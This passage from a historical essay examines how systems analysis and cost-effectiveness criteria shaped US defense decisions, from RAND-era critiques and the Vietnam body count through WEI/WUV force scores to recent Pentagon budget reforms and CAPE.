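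An analyst could answer that a government's first duty is to its own citizens, so *w* should be zero. This moral position is defensible, but no calculation produced it. The two sides can also cooperate without a higher *w*. If they can verify an agreement to act alike, the only possible outcomes are 5 for both or −5 for both, and selfish governments will choose to disarm. Hitch had recognized in 1960 that both sides in a nuclear contest could share an interest, so Rapoport's criticism applied to some strategists more than others.

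The political scientist Philip Green concentrated on the academics who wrote about deterrence. In *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, he found it striking that social scientists, not military planners, had produced this literature. He argued in his book *Deadly Logic* (1966) that their political and moral premises entered as assumptions before any analysis began. One of his targets was Herman Kahn, who had helped teach RAND's course on systems analysis. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn listed outcomes he called "tragic but distinguishable", which ranged from 2 million American dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery.

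Kahn was right that 20 million deaths are better than 80 million, and a planner who refuses to distinguish them will plan badly. But ranking policies by deaths contains a premise that some people reject. In an invented example, a policy of large shelters and firm diplomacy carries a 10 per cent risk of a war that kills 20 million. A more cautious policy without shelters carries a 3 per cent risk of a war that kills 80 million. The expected deaths are 2 million and 2.4 million, so the shelter policy looks better. Suppose, however, that any nuclear war does a further harm *F*, perhaps to democratic government or to later generations, measured as an equivalent number of deaths. The cautious policy is better if

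0.03(80 million + *F*) < 0.10(20 million + *F*),

which holds when *F* is more than about 5.7 million. Someone who thinks nuclear war would do little lasting harm beyond the deaths will choose one policy, and someone who thinks it would end constitutional government will choose the other.

Green was less convincing about some of the policy itself. He wrote that the United States had decided to possess a clear first-strike capability, and called this irrational in the long run. McNamara's September 1961 memorandum, then secret, rejected a full first-strike capability as an objective. But Soviet leaders could not read it, and a large force aimed at their bases might have worried them as much as one built for a first strike.

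Assumptions about what Soviet leaders valued also shaped the results. James Schlesinger, a RAND economist who became Secretary of Defense in 1973, agreed with the outside critics on this point, writing in 1968 that strategy "depends on the image of the foe". A reassessment of his RAND papers by the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2024) reports that he complained that American projections had swung between picturing the Soviets as brutes who understood only force and as urbane partners in détente. He traced both pictures to the mistake of assuming a "rational" adversary with American values and habits. McNamara's assured-destruction threshold also depended on such a picture of the Soviets.

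### Choices that readers could not see

To show that a study hid a value choice, a critic has to find an undisclosed value judgment and show that a reasonable change in it would alter the study's ranking. Many suspicious studies meet only one of these two conditions.

Schlesinger (1967), in *Systems Analysis and the Political Process*, describes a proposal that at first seems to hide a value choice. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep three uranium enrichment plants running, although the military no longer needed them. It expected a strain on capacity around 1980, so it proposed to enrich uranium early for the power reactors of that time. Spending the money 15 years ahead makes sense only if the cost of enrichment will rise by a factor of at least (1 + *r*)¹⁵, where *r* is the discount rate. At 5 per cent, the rate Schlesinger used for the sake of argument, the cost would have to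 roughly double. At 2 per cent it would have to rise by only about 35 per cent, and at 10 per cent it would have to more than quadruple.

Schlesinger expected the cost of enrichment to fall, because the technology was improving and the Commission itself kept predicting cheaper electricity, the main expense. If costs fall, producing early is the worse choice at any positive discount rate. If everyone had expected costs to rise by half, the choice would have depended on how heavily to discount the future, which is partly a value judgment. The Commission's main fault was therefore a doubtful forecast.

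A better example is Kent's 1964 study, which measured success in surviving Americans. Kent dropped blast shelters from it because missile defense also protected factories. Suppose, with invented figures, that $1 billion spent on blast shelters saves 1.2 million people, while the same sum spent on missile defense saves 1 million people and ten factories. Missile defense is the better purchase only if the ten factories are worth more than 200,000 lives. The civil defense analysts knew about Kent's choice and objected to it, but an official who saw only the percentages of survivors could not have learned that factories had helped to decide the ranking.

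Schlesinger thought there was plenty of deceit in government studies but doubted that it was the main problem. He wrote that a very large part of the bias came from honest conviction, and that more honest or more intelligent staff would not remove it. Conviction also affected how senior officials reviewed studies, since they asked searching questions about data when they disliked a conclusion and tended to accept conclusions they approved of. Schlesinger had heard a rumor, which he could not confirm, that the Pentagon's research office was far more willing to call a technology ready when it wanted the contract. McNamara was stricter about the RS-70's radar than about his own missile transmitters, which fits this pattern.

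Such omissions failed the standard that Enthoven set. In a passage that Perry quotes, he wrote that analysis must be honest, with accurate calculations and no arbitrary suppression of alternatives. The analyst also had to show the policymaker "exactly how and where value judgments enter", so that he could make his own. The criticism that some studies hid value choices therefore holds, even by the standards of McNamara's own staff. The examples do not show how common the fault was, and secrecy made it hard for outsiders to find out.

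### Choices that no large study could avoid

Showing that high-level studies cannot avoid value choices takes an argument more than a collection of cases. Suppose one force is better at destroying missile sites and another costs less. If nobody has agreed on what a missile site is worth, any analyst who ranks the forces has set a price for one, whether written down or not. The only exception is when one option dominates the others.

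McNamara's decision on the strategic forces for 1963 relied on an unstated judgment of what destroying a target was worth. The extra $10 billion he refused the services would have destroyed about 115 more military targets in the optimistic case and about 420 more in the pessimistic one. If those targets were equally valuable and were the only benefit, his refusal implies that each was worth less than about $87 million in the optimistic case, or about $24 million in the pessimistic one. An official who valued a target at $50 million would have agreed with McNamara if he expected the optimistic case and sided with the services if he expected the pessimistic one. McNamara may have had sound reasons for a low figure, but he had to assume one, at least implicitly.

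Insiders openly conceded that their analyses involved value judgments. Schlesinger wrote in a footnote on the criterion problem that nobody had yet devised adequate measures of merit for most higher-order problems, and that the "irreducibly subjective element" would remain substantial even if the measures improved. Enthoven wrote that analysis could not be objective in the sense of being independent of values. In *Rational Action* (2015), the historian William Thomas disputes the view that early policy analysts believed mathematics could replace judgment. The RAND economists' papers on criteria, from 1951 on, support his argument.

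Schlesinger (1967), in *On Relating Non-Technical Elements to System Studies*, held that analysts could defensibly leave out broad political and social factors to deal with one critical part of a problem. The chief difficulties came when officials moved from the study to a decision, because even studies with modest aims contained implicit non-technical assumptions. Even a careful study could therefore mislead. An analyst might write that a force was the cheapest way to destroy a given list of targets, and an official might take this to mean that the country should buy it. This argument weakens the critics' charge against the best analysts, but not the claim that value choices were presented as technical results.

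Schlesinger thought McNamara's largest savings came from cases of dominance, where the Pentagon was wasting money in ways that served nobody, so analysts did not need to choose between competing values. Once they had removed the obvious waste, their studies became subtler and, he suspected, not necessarily as productive. The remaining options were more likely to involve conflicts between aims.

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, took the argument to Congress. His subcommittee on national security questioned Enthoven in September and October 1967, and the testimony makes up the second part of the U.S. Senate's *Planning, programming, budgeting* (1967). In July 1968 the subcommittee considered whether PPBS suited foreign affairs. In his opening statement, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Planning-Programming-Budgeting* (1968), Jackson warned that finding "quantitative surrogates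 for qualitative judgments" could produce irrelevant paperwork and, more seriously, distort the issues that officials had to decide. He accepted that analysts could in principle quantify a large part of many defense decisions, but he thought that in foreign policy intangible factors often mattered more than measurable ones and long plans could slow a government's response to events.

The day's witness was William Gaud, head of the Agency for International Development, which ran most American foreign aid. He was friendly to PPBS and said his agency had found the basic approach quite useful. Nearly three-quarters of the agency's request was for long-term development. Most of the rest was "supporting assistance", which met immediate political and security needs, chiefly in Vietnam. Gaud said formal analysis was of little use for supporting assistance because the objectives kept changing, the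 costs over several years were highly uncertain and there were few alternative means. Even for technical projects, he said, good management usually meant sending the right people, seeing what worked and then supporting it. Gaud had no reason to exaggerate these limits, so his testimony is stronger evidence for Jackson's view than an opponent's complaint would have been.

### Bargaining inside the analysis

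Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, thought the analysts were practicing politics without admitting it. He wrote in 1961 that the crucial aspect of budgeting is "whose preferences are to prevail" (quoted in Jones and McCaffery, *Aaron Wildavsky, Incrementalism, and Defense Budgeting*, 1994). In *PPBS* (1967), he distinguished two meanings of efficiency. In "pure efficiency", someone else sets the objective, and a technician finds the cheapest way to meet it or the most of it that a fixed sum will buy. In "mixed efficiency", the analyst changes the objective to suit the resources.

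Wohlstetter's base study was close to pure efficiency, since it took its aim, the destruction of a set of Soviet factories, as given. McNamara's staff practiced mixed efficiency when they found diminishing returns and settled for less damage to military targets than the services had proposed. A sensible government does adjust its aims to its means, but Wildavsky argued that choosing the aim is political work. He expected program budgeting to favor the President and department heads, who would define the programs, over the bureaus, congressional committees and local interests that had bargained over the old budget.

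Lofgren (2017), in *History of Thought in Defense Acquisitions*, quotes a 1966 passage in which Wildavsky asked who was to blame if "the economic tail wags the political dog". Wildavsky thought it unfair to blame economists for preaching efficiency when they had met so little resistance.

To prove that the method itself shifts power, a critic would need to show who gained after agencies adopted it, and that they would not have gained otherwise. The Pentagon fits Wildavsky's prediction, but Schlesinger explained it differently. He called the Pentagon an "abnormally easy place" to apply program budgeting because the 1958 law had already given the Secretary authority over the services, and because few voters depended on the military as farmers depended on irrigation. The foreign aid agency provides no clear evidence of a shift either. Gaud's staff in Washington had cut about $800 million, nearly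 a quarter, from the requests of the agency's missions abroad, leaving $2.5 billion. But he told Jackson that cuts of this size were not unusual, and the agency had reviewed requests in this way since at least 1961.

In some civilian agencies, the method strengthened the people it should have restrained. Congress had long required cost-benefit calculations for water projects. To justify a dam at Marble Canyon, on the Colorado River, the Bureau of Reclamation calculated costs by assuming that the power plant would average 80 per cent of its maximum output. After critics objected, the Bureau described a different use for the plant, and the figure fell to 50 per cent. At the same total cost, each unit of electricity would then cost 60 per cent more. Power available at times of high demand may be worth a higher price, so the dam was not necessarily a bad investment. But according to Schlesinger,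 nobody made the Bureau redo its calculation.

These cases suggest that analysis favors whoever commissions it and controls the figures, a weaker claim than Wildavsky's. At least one student of management, Whitehead (1967), was already treating bargaining as part of the process. Whitehead's MIT thesis, *Uses and Limitations of Systems Analysis*, which includes two case studies from the Defense Department, examined how systems analysis worked within that process. RAND's Quade (1969) also moved some way toward the critics in *The Systems Approach and Public Policy*, which said that analysts had to adapt their approach to decentralized authority and political considerations.

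Schlesinger's best reply to Wildavsky was that people could use numbers to expose interests as well as to serve them. Once a study showed the cost of supporting a favored group, the public might still pay, but the program's defenders could no longer rely on ideology alone. He gave systems analysis "two and a half cheers" on grounds like these. His own example of Marble Canyon shows that this works only if somebody with power wants to see the right figure.

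Wildavsky later argued that program budgets also make mistakes harder to correct. In a 1978 article quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Has program budgeting failed the world over?* (2020), he compared them with old-fashioned budgets for staff, supplies and maintenance. Because those categories do not depend on particular objectives, a government can change its aims and keep the organization. When money goes to an objective, abandoning the objective means abandoning the organization. But in the early 1960s, McNamara changed the missile program's main justification twice in two years while the planned number of missiles hardly changed. He could replace the objective easily because the money was not tied to it.

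### What the method leaves out and what it changes

Schlesinger identified a bias that could arise even if everyone was disinterested. Analysts can usually express most costs in money, but they can measure only some of the benefits, so a cost-benefit study may turn into a crude comparison of costs. Suppose one system costs $2 billion and is worth $10 billion, while another costs $5 billion and is worth $15 billion. The net gains are $8 billion and $10 billion, so the more expensive system is better. If the analyst can measure only half of each system's benefits, the gains appear to be $3 billion and $2.5 billion, so the cheaper system looks better.

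McNamara's criterion for the RS-70 favored the cheaper option because it gave the bomber no credit for finding mobile targets, while the Air Force's count of surviving bombers favored the expensive one. Schlesinger acknowledged that the government's habit of spending lavishly on vague objectives might be the larger problem. To prove a general bias toward cheap options, a critic would need a broad sample of studies and some way to value what each had left out. The examples show only that the bias can occur and that its direction depends partly on who adds the missing benefits.

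Some values are hard to include in an analysis because they do not come in amounts. Schlesinger's example was wilderness. Land managers commonly divided land among several uses until the last bit of each was equally valuable, much as a planner divides money between missiles and bombers. But a wilderness with a few roads and a little logging is no longer a wilderness. Suppose the best mixture of logging and camping in a valley is worth 10, while the untouched valley is worth 12. An analyst who adjusts the mixture a little at a time will arrive at 10 and miss the better choice, because the first road destroys the extra value. The analyst can correct this by treating "leave it alone" as a separate option. Schlesinger worried that a search for efficiency would distract people from asking whether they wanted efficiency there at all, and he warned that analysis might "disguise fundamental choice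 problems as efficiency problems".

The sociologist Ida Hoos studied engineers' use of systems analysis in social policy. California had hired aerospace companies, including Lockheed and North American Aviation, to analyze public problems such as crime and transportation. In *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* (1972), Hoos argued that the analysts defined each problem to suit their techniques. If analysts measure crime by arrests, for example, a neighborhood with more police may appear to have more crime, and a program that sends police there will seem well targeted.

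Institutions that do without formal analysis have the same fault, however. Schlesinger described the Forest Service as strongly influenced by professional foresters, who valued trees for their own sake and regarded visitors from the towns as a nuisance. It reportedly invested too much in timber and too little in recreation, which was also part of its job. The foresters had a criterion long before PPBS arrived, and a broader analysis might have corrected it. Hoos's criticism is still valid as a warning about particular measures, but it does not show that public agencies judged better without analysis.

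Laurence Tribe, a law professor at Harvard, made the most far-reaching argument. In "Policy Science: Analysis or Ideology?" (1972), he denied that analysts could take people's values as given and merely serve them. He argued that the method concentrates on results, so it tends to neglect how a decision is made and whether people have rights, and that a society's choices also help shape what its members later want. His best-known example came in a 1974 article about Los Angeles County, which had put some 900 plastic trees and shrubs along a boulevard. A study of what drivers wanted might support the plastic trees, since they give some of the same pleasure as real ones and survive the traffic, but people who grow up among them may care less about real trees.

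In the valley example, a generation raised without wilderness might value the untouched land at 6 instead of 12. Development would then look correct in hindsight, judged by values it had helped to produce. Measuring preferences more accurately would not solve this problem, because the ranking depends on whether the analyst measures the preferences of people today or of people whom the decision has changed.

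Tribe's argument shows that systems analysis can change values, but showing that it did would require evidence of what officials and citizens cared about before and after they used it. Schlesinger supplied a little evidence in 1967, although he was forecasting and welcomed the effect. He expected analysis to change how agencies saw their problems, even when they used it only to justify decisions they had already made.

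The sociologist Elizabeth Popp Berman gives a much fuller history in *Thinking Like an Economist* (2022), which follows the RAND economists' way of reasoning from the Pentagon into Johnson's civilian agencies. The Nixon administration stopped requiring PPBS in those agencies in 1971, but many of the analysis offices survived, and new schools of public policy trained people to staff them. Berman argues that efficiency came to seem a neutral standard in Washington, and that officials found it harder to defend policies on grounds of equality or rights. Her history is the best evidence for the claim that the method favors some values, though it covers a whole profession's influence over several decades. It cannot separate the method's effect from that of other causes in the same years, including changes in electoral politics.

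## Body counts, force scores and present Pentagon practice, 1965–2026

Unlike the bombers in an analyst's study, soldiers may change how they fight if they know how their commander measures progress. In Vietnam, the American command judged officers by figures those same officers supplied, which gave them a reason to change both what they did and what they reported. In 1976 the psychologist Donald Campbell stated the general rule that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

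### The body count

Most of South Vietnam had no front line, so commanders could not measure progress by ground gained. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, American officials gave General William Westmoreland, the US commander, the goal of inflicting losses, by the end of the year, as fast as the enemy could put new men into the field. Officers called the moment when losses overtook replacements the "crossover point". The main evidence for enemy losses was the body count, the number of enemy dead that American and allied troops reported.

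Westmoreland told President Johnson in April 1967 that his forces seemed to have reached the crossover point everywhere except in the two northernmost provinces. Counting errors could easily create that impression. Suppose troops report 2,000 enemy dead a week and the enemy replaces 1,600, so his force appears to shrink by 400. If 30 per cent of the reported dead did not exist, the true loss is 1,400 and the force is growing by 200. If another 300 of the dead were part-time militia whom the command left out of its estimate of enemy strength, the force it was tracking is growing by 500. In 1967 the CIA and Westmoreland's headquarters fought over whether to include the militia in that estimate, and the CIA analyst Sam Adams pointed out that they were among the casualties in any case.

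Many senior officers distrusted the count. Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held command in Vietnam, and nearly two-thirds replied. In *The War Managers* (1977) he reported that 61 per cent thought units had often inflated the count, and that only 2 per cent considered it a valid measure of progress. Some blamed the interest McNamara and other superiors took in it. The generals answered after the war had gone badly and had good reason to disown the measure, but they were also admitting a fault in their own commands.

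The size of the error is harder to establish. In *America in Vietnam* (1978), the political scientist Guenter Lewy started with the official total of about 950,000 enemy dead from 1965 to 1974. He subtracted the 30 per cent that Defense Department officials thought necessary to correct for inflated counts, which left about 666,000. He then guessed that a third of these, about 222,000, were civilians, which left about 444,000. In 1995 the Vietnamese government said that 1.1 million of its fighters had died between 1954 and 1975. That figure covers more years and probably includes many men whose bodies American troops never saw, so it doesn't show that the count was accurate, but it makes it less certain that the overall total was far too high.

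A unit could also raise its count by killing civilians, which was a worse effect than false reporting. From December 1968 to May 1969 the Ninth Infantry Division, whose commander pressed his officers hard for kills, reported 10,899 enemy dead in the Mekong Delta in an operation called Speedy Express. It captured 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. Guerrillas sometimes carried off their weapons, and some of the dead may have been unarmed porters, but an internal Army report later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the dead could have been civilians. More accurate counting would not have prevented those deaths, but a better measure might have, as might a command that did not reward officers for a high count.

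In *No Sure Victory* (2011), the historian Gregory Daddis warns against blaming everything on the body count. He describes an army that collected an enormous range of statistics with little idea which of them mattered. The body count was prominent partly because nobody could agree on what else would show that the United States was winning.

### What the systems analysts did in the war

McNamara's systems analysts did not choose the strategy of attrition, though people often blame them for the body count. Enthoven and Smith wrote in 1971 that their office had no role in the war before June 1965 and never had a prominent one. The office tracked troop deployments and studied their cost. In January 1967 it began to publish a regular report on the war, despite the Joint Chiefs' objections. Enthoven and Smith had an obvious interest in distancing themselves from a failed war, but the documents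 largely support their account.

Their office also produced one of the best criticisms of the crossover point. When Westmoreland asked for about 200,000 more troops in the spring of 1967, Enthoven advised McNamara against it in a memorandum of 4 May. His staff had found that the enemy started the shooting in more than 90 per cent of company-sized firefights. The enemy could therefore decide how often to fight, and Enthoven thought it could hold its losses to about 2,000 a week however many Americans were there. Thomas Thayer, who ran the office's work on the war, published much of its data in *War Without Fronts* (1985), which shows the same pattern over a longer period.

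On this evidence, the crossover point would have been a poor criterion even if every report had been honest. *L* depended mainly on the enemy's decisions, so more American effort would not necessarily raise it. Johnson approved only about 50,000 of the troops, but the strategy did not change. Enthoven's office could criticize the criterion but had no authority to replace it.

### Grading the hamlets

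The command also tried to measure its control of the population. Under the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in January 1967, American district advisers graded more than 12,000 hamlets every month. They marked each from A to E on 18 indicators, nine on security and nine on development, and gave enemy-held hamlets a separate mark. Late that year officials announced that 67 per cent of South Vietnam's people lived in relatively secure places. The enemy's Tet offensive struck cities across the country two months later.

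An adviser might be responsible for dozens of hamlets, some of which he rarely saw, and low grades could reflect badly on his own work. In 1970 the command tried to reduce this pressure by having advisers answer detailed factual questions, which a computer in Saigon combined into grades using a formula they did not know. Advisers could still shade their answers, but they no longer chose the grades themselves. Thayer thought the system was useful for following trends, though not for judging a particular hamlet.

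Planners also used the new scores to help choose targets for air strikes. The computer produced a score with decimals and then rounded it, so two hamlets with almost the same score could receive different grades, and the one with the lower grade was more likely to be bombed. The economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared such hamlets in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018). They found that bombing increased communist activity and weakened local government, which means a low score helped cause the insecurity it was supposed to measure.

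### Adding up a division

In Europe, by contrast, the Army had to compare forces that had never fought each other. In 1972 it asked its Concepts Analysis Agency for a score to approximate the value of NATO and Warsaw Pact ground forces. The result, Weapon Effectiveness Indices/Weighted Unit Values (WEI/WUV), went through three versions by 1979. Watts describes the method in enough detail to trace the calculation of a division's score.

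The agency sorted weapons into nine categories and chose a reference weapon in each. It then scored the other weapons in the category against that one. For armored personnel carriers the index was

0.3*F* + 0.3*M* + 0.15*S* + 0.25*T*,

where *F* is firepower, *M* mobility, *S* survivability and *T* the number of troops carried, each relative to the American M113. Firepower had a formula of its own, and mobility was a sum of at least 11 terms. Suppose a new carrier matches the M113 in mobility and survivability, has 40 per cent more firepower and carries 20 per cent fewer men. Its index is 0.42 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.07, so it counts as the better vehicle. An officer who mainly wanted to move infantry might prefer weights of 0.10 for firepower and 0.45 for troops. The same vehicle would then score 0.95 and count as worse.

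The agency next multiplied each weapon's index by the number of those weapons in the division. A hypothetical American division of the period had 150 M60A3 tanks with an index of 1.11 and 150 M1s with an index of 1.31, for a total of 363. The agency then multiplied that total by the tank category's weight of 94 and added up the weighted totals for all the categories.

| Category | Number of weapons | Number × index | Category weight | Score |
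|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 300 | 363 | 94 | 34,122 |
| Attack helicopters | 39 | 53 | 109 | 5,762 |
| Air defense weapons | 24 | 24 | 56 | 1,344 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 228 | 228 | 71 | 16,188 |
| Armored personnel carriers | 500 | 500 | 30 | 15,000 |
| Artillery | 93 | 96 | 99 | 9,468 |
| Antitank weapons | 699 | 350 | 73 | 25,573 |
| Mortars | 95 | 94 | 55 | 5,151 |
| Small arms | 2,295 | 2,522 | 4 | 10,089 |
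| Division total | | | | 122,696 |

(The agency rounded only at the end, so some rows do not multiply out exactly.)

The category weights set exchange rates between weapons that do different jobs. An M60A3 tank was worth about 104 points and an M16 rifle 4, so one tank counted as much as 26 rifles. Two launchers for the TOW antitank missile, at about 58 points each, counted for more than a tank. The agency got these rates from panels of officers and other specialists using the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own until they largely agree. Nobody had measured the rates in battle. The agency sensibly used different weights for attack and defense, but a planner then had to know which side would be attacking before he could say which was stronger.

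Changing the weights can reverse the balance. An invented opponent has more tanks than the American division (500 after applying the index), fewer antitank weapons (150) and 60,000 points for everything else. With the agency's weights, the opponent scores 117,950, so the American division is 4 per cent stronger. If another panel valued tanks at 120 and antitank weapons at 50, the opponent would score 127,500 and the American division about 124,100. The opponent would then be nearly 3 per cent stronger, although neither side's weapons had changed.

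By these scores, the Warsaw Pact's advantage over NATO on the ground in Central Europe grew from 1.5 to 1 in 1965 to 1.85 to 1 in 1977. The trend worried the Pentagon, and Watts says it prompted William Perry, who ran defense research, to start the program of stealth aircraft and precision weapons that became known as the offset strategy. But the ratio left out tactical aircraft, in which both sides thought NATO had a large advantage.

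Force ratios of any kind were also doubtful predictors of who would win. Robert McQuie, an operations researcher, compared troop numbers in 571 battles fought since 1600. The defense held in 36 per cent of cases when attackers had between 3.5 and 4 times as many men, and in only 45 per cent when the attackers were outnumbered. These figures show that a planner can predict little from the ratio alone. They do not show that numbers are useless, because commanders may have attacked with fewer men mainly when they had some other advantage, such as surprise. In 1992 E. B. Vandiver, head of the agency that had produced WEI/WUV, wrote that "no one knows the meaning" of such scores, because nobody had defined what a point stood for.

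### Studies as ammunition

The RAND economist J. A. Stockfisch found similar weaknesses in the Pentagon's studies of combat generally. His 1975 report *Models, Data, and War* concluded that much of this work fell seriously short in its standards of data and analysis. His *Incentives and Information Quality in Defense Management* (1976) tried to explain why. Few computer models of combat had ever been tested against evidence, and the sources of most of their numbers were unclear. Analysts could therefore reach widely different conclusions that looked equally objective.

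Stockfisch mostly blamed the people who wanted the studies. The Defense Department spent $176.1 million on studies and analysis in fiscal 1974, and the services sponsored more than four-fifths of it. A service that needed a study to get funding for a weapon had little reason to pay for a field trial that might embarrass it. As with the body count, the people who supplied the figures stood to gain or lose by them.

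Blackett and Zuckerman had complained that postwar analysts lacked data from a real war. Stockfisch did not accept this as an excuse. When he read an account of British wartime research on submarines, he was struck by how often the same work could have been done in peacetime with exercises and trials.

His remedy was to give each service a larger block of money, with a fixed limit, and more freedom to spend it. An Army that exaggerated the value of a new tank would then be taking money from its own artillery, so it would want an accurate estimate. This could improve studies within a service, but it would not help the Secretary decide how to divide money between the Army and the Navy, and the services would still have every reason to exaggerate when they argued over their shares.

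### Andrew Marshall's answer

Andrew Marshall worked on the criterion problem at RAND in the 1950s and ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015. His office compared American and Soviet forces without reducing them to one score. A typical assessment described both sides' objectives, the long-term trends, the important differences between the two forces, and what remained unknown. It ended with two or three problems or opportunities for the Secretary of Defense to consider but did not recommend how many weapons to buy.

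Marshall used measures but did not treat any of them as decisive. His 1978 assessment of Europe included the WEI/WUV ratios, and in 1986 he wrote that such scores helped to show long-term trends but clearly failed to predict the results of military operations.

His best-known argument concerned the share of the Soviet economy that went to the military, which most comparisons of forces ignored. In 1973 the CIA put this share at 6 or 7 per cent, about the same as in the United States. But American analysts also believed that the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one and that the Soviet Union spent more on its forces than the United States did. Spending equal to 6 per cent of the American economy would be 12 per cent of an economy half as large, so the three estimates could not all be right. The share mattered because it suggested a different objective for American policy. The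 United States could look for competitions that were expensive for the Soviet Union instead of matching Soviet forces.

Marshall's approach is hard to check. He gave his staff no fixed method and compared an assessment to a doctoral dissertation, so another analyst could not easily repeat one. The assessments were also written for the Secretary of Defense personally, which kept most critics from seeing them. Watts, who admires the approach, served twice on Marshall's staff. An official who has read a net assessment also still needs some rule for ranking options when he divides up the budget. Marshall thought the Secretary should choose that rule and left the choice to him.

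### From PPBS to the present

The Pentagon kept PPBS after the civilian agencies dropped it, but Melvin Laird, President Nixon's first Secretary of Defense, had the services write their own programs within spending limits he set. The analysts, who had previously written drafts for the services to comment on, now reviewed the services' programs. The system still works roughly this way, though it has been called Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) since 2003.

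Enthoven's old office is now Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), which took its present name and form in 2009. It estimates what weapons will cost, reviews the services' programs and advises the Secretary on the final balance among them. It has about 150 staff, according to DefenseScoop's *Nominee for Pentagon CAPE director says office's workforce is strained* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Senate confirms Coast Guard's new top admiral, other key DoD officials* (2025) says it has historically had a powerful influence on defense budgets.

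CAPE also influences the criterion at an earlier stage, through the analysis of alternatives, the study that compares ways of meeting a military need before the Pentagon commits to a weapon. A service usually carries out the study, but CAPE issues the guidance beforehand and judges afterward whether the study is good enough. The study is supposed to let officials trade off effectiveness, suitability and cost over a system's whole life, so the guidance on what to count as effectiveness can matter as much as the calculations.

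Michael Payne, then CAPE's acting director, reported in written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee in November 2025 (*Advance Policy Questions for Michael Payne*) that the office's cost estimates and the services' own now typically differ by only about 2 per cent. Both sets of estimates could still be wrong, but there is now little argument about the cost side of most comparisons. The disputes are about what the money should achieve. The senators complained that the Pentagon had repeatedly delayed and cut back missile defenses for Guam, and that officials had often told them CAPE's "analyses and advocacy" had been decisive.

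Payne answered, here and several times elsewhere, that CAPE advises and does not make policy, as Enthoven had said of his own office in the 1960s. Others do sign the decisions, but CAPE cannot rank the defense of Guam against another purchase without some view of what the island's bases are worth in a war with China. Payne also conceded that people had often seen CAPE as overstepping its role.

The House's version of the defense act for fiscal 2024 would have abolished the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), but the final law instead required a separate team to examine CAPE's methods, assumptions and data. By September 2025 Congress had heard nothing about the team's creation, and Payne, the nominee for CAPE director, agreed that the team should not report to the director. The Senate confirmed him that December by 53 votes to 43 (Congress.wiki, *PN445-7*, 2025). CAPE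 still appears in the Department of Defense's *Key Officials* (June 2026).

### The return of the ratio

In 2020 the Mitchell Institute, which belongs to the Air Force's main professional association, urged the Pentagon to compare aircraft by "cost-per-effect" instead of unit price, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The objection to unit price is sound. If one expensive stealth aircraft can do a job that otherwise takes several cheaper aircraft and their escorts, the cheaper aircraft may cost more in total. But the proposal also suits the Air Force, which buys expensive aircraft. Cost per effect is also a ratio, so it has the faults that McKean described in ratio criteria in the 1950s.

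Congress asked the Air Force to report on the idea, and RAND helped it respond. *An Enterprise Cost-Effectiveness Approach to Decisionmaking* (Mouton, Bartels et al., 2022) concluded that the idea was not really new and suggested extending ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis to all the services together. *Beyond Cost-per-Unit* (Bond, Greenfield et al., 2024) examined such measures for the Army and warned that comparisons become harder when objectives are unclear, when a purchase has side benefits or unintended consequences, and when technologies depend on one another. RAND's economists had given much the same warnings seventy years earlier, using the terms suboptimization and spillover.

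The Navy's recent fighting in the Red Sea shows how a cost ratio can mislead. Critics objected that destroyers were using expensive missiles to shoot down cheap drones. Suppose a missile costs $2 million and a drone $20,000, a ratio of 100 to 1 in the attacker's favor. War on the Rocks, a defense magazine, points out that the missile is protecting a $2.5 billion ship and hundreds of sailors. Even if we count only the price of the ship, the shot is worth taking if it lowers the chance of losing the ship by more than 0.08 percentage points. The ratio matters again if the Navy is running out of missiles it would need in another war, because the true cost of a shot is then much more than $2 million.

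Supporters of cost-per-effect now want to apply it to whole campaigns rather than single engagements. The Mitchell Institute's *From Platform Costs to Campaign Effects*, published in August 2026, argues that the Pentagon still has no framework for this and proposes standard costs and a set of linked models. This approach would capture many interactions that a simple ratio misses. It would also give great influence to whoever writes the scenarios, since an aircraft ideal for a war over Taiwan may be poor value in Europe. Another article in War on the Rocks concedes that the method does not work for aims such as deterrence.

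### Speed as a criterion

Recent reforms have mostly been about speed. Congress created a commission on the budget system. Its interim report, in August 2023, made 13 immediate recommendations and listed 10 larger changes to consider (Harris 2023, *Capitol Hill commission urges overhaul of Pentagon budget planning*). In its final report, in March 2024, the commission proposed replacing PPBE with a "Defense Resourcing System" that would tie budgets more closely to strategy and let managers move money more easily. Payne supported most of the recommendations. A closer tie to strategy would help analysts only if the strategy specified which aims take priority when they conflict.

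The defense act for fiscal 2026 went further in naming a goal. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary*, it gives the acquisition system "one primary objective", which is to equip troops quickly with what they need in the most cost-effective way practicable. This combines at least three objectives: speed, meeting the troops' needs, and cost-effectiveness. If one missile will be ready in two years at $3 million each and another in five years at $1 million, an official cannot tell from the law which to buy. He has to decide whether getting missiles three years sooner is worth an extra $2 million each. The objective repeats the old error of seeking the most effect at the least cost, with time added.

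The changes also move some choices back to the services. A council of senior officers from all the services used to review and approve each service's requirements. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary* describes ending that approval and having the council concentrate on problems the services share. New portfolio executives will manage groups of related weapons and should be able to make trade-offs within a group faster than the old system could. Officials above them will still have to make trade-offs between groups, like those between McNamara's programs. The Pentagon has set up a board to match needs with money, and Payne expected CAPE to supply much of its analysis.

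Faster buying also makes early evidence more valuable, because it leaves less time to discover wrong assumptions. Payne himself said that the Pentagon often chooses an option that looks cheapest on assumptions that later prove false, and he wanted more trials before major decisions. Yet in 2025 the Pentagon made large cuts to the office that oversees weapons testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Stockfisch's complaint about untested models will therefore probably still apply.

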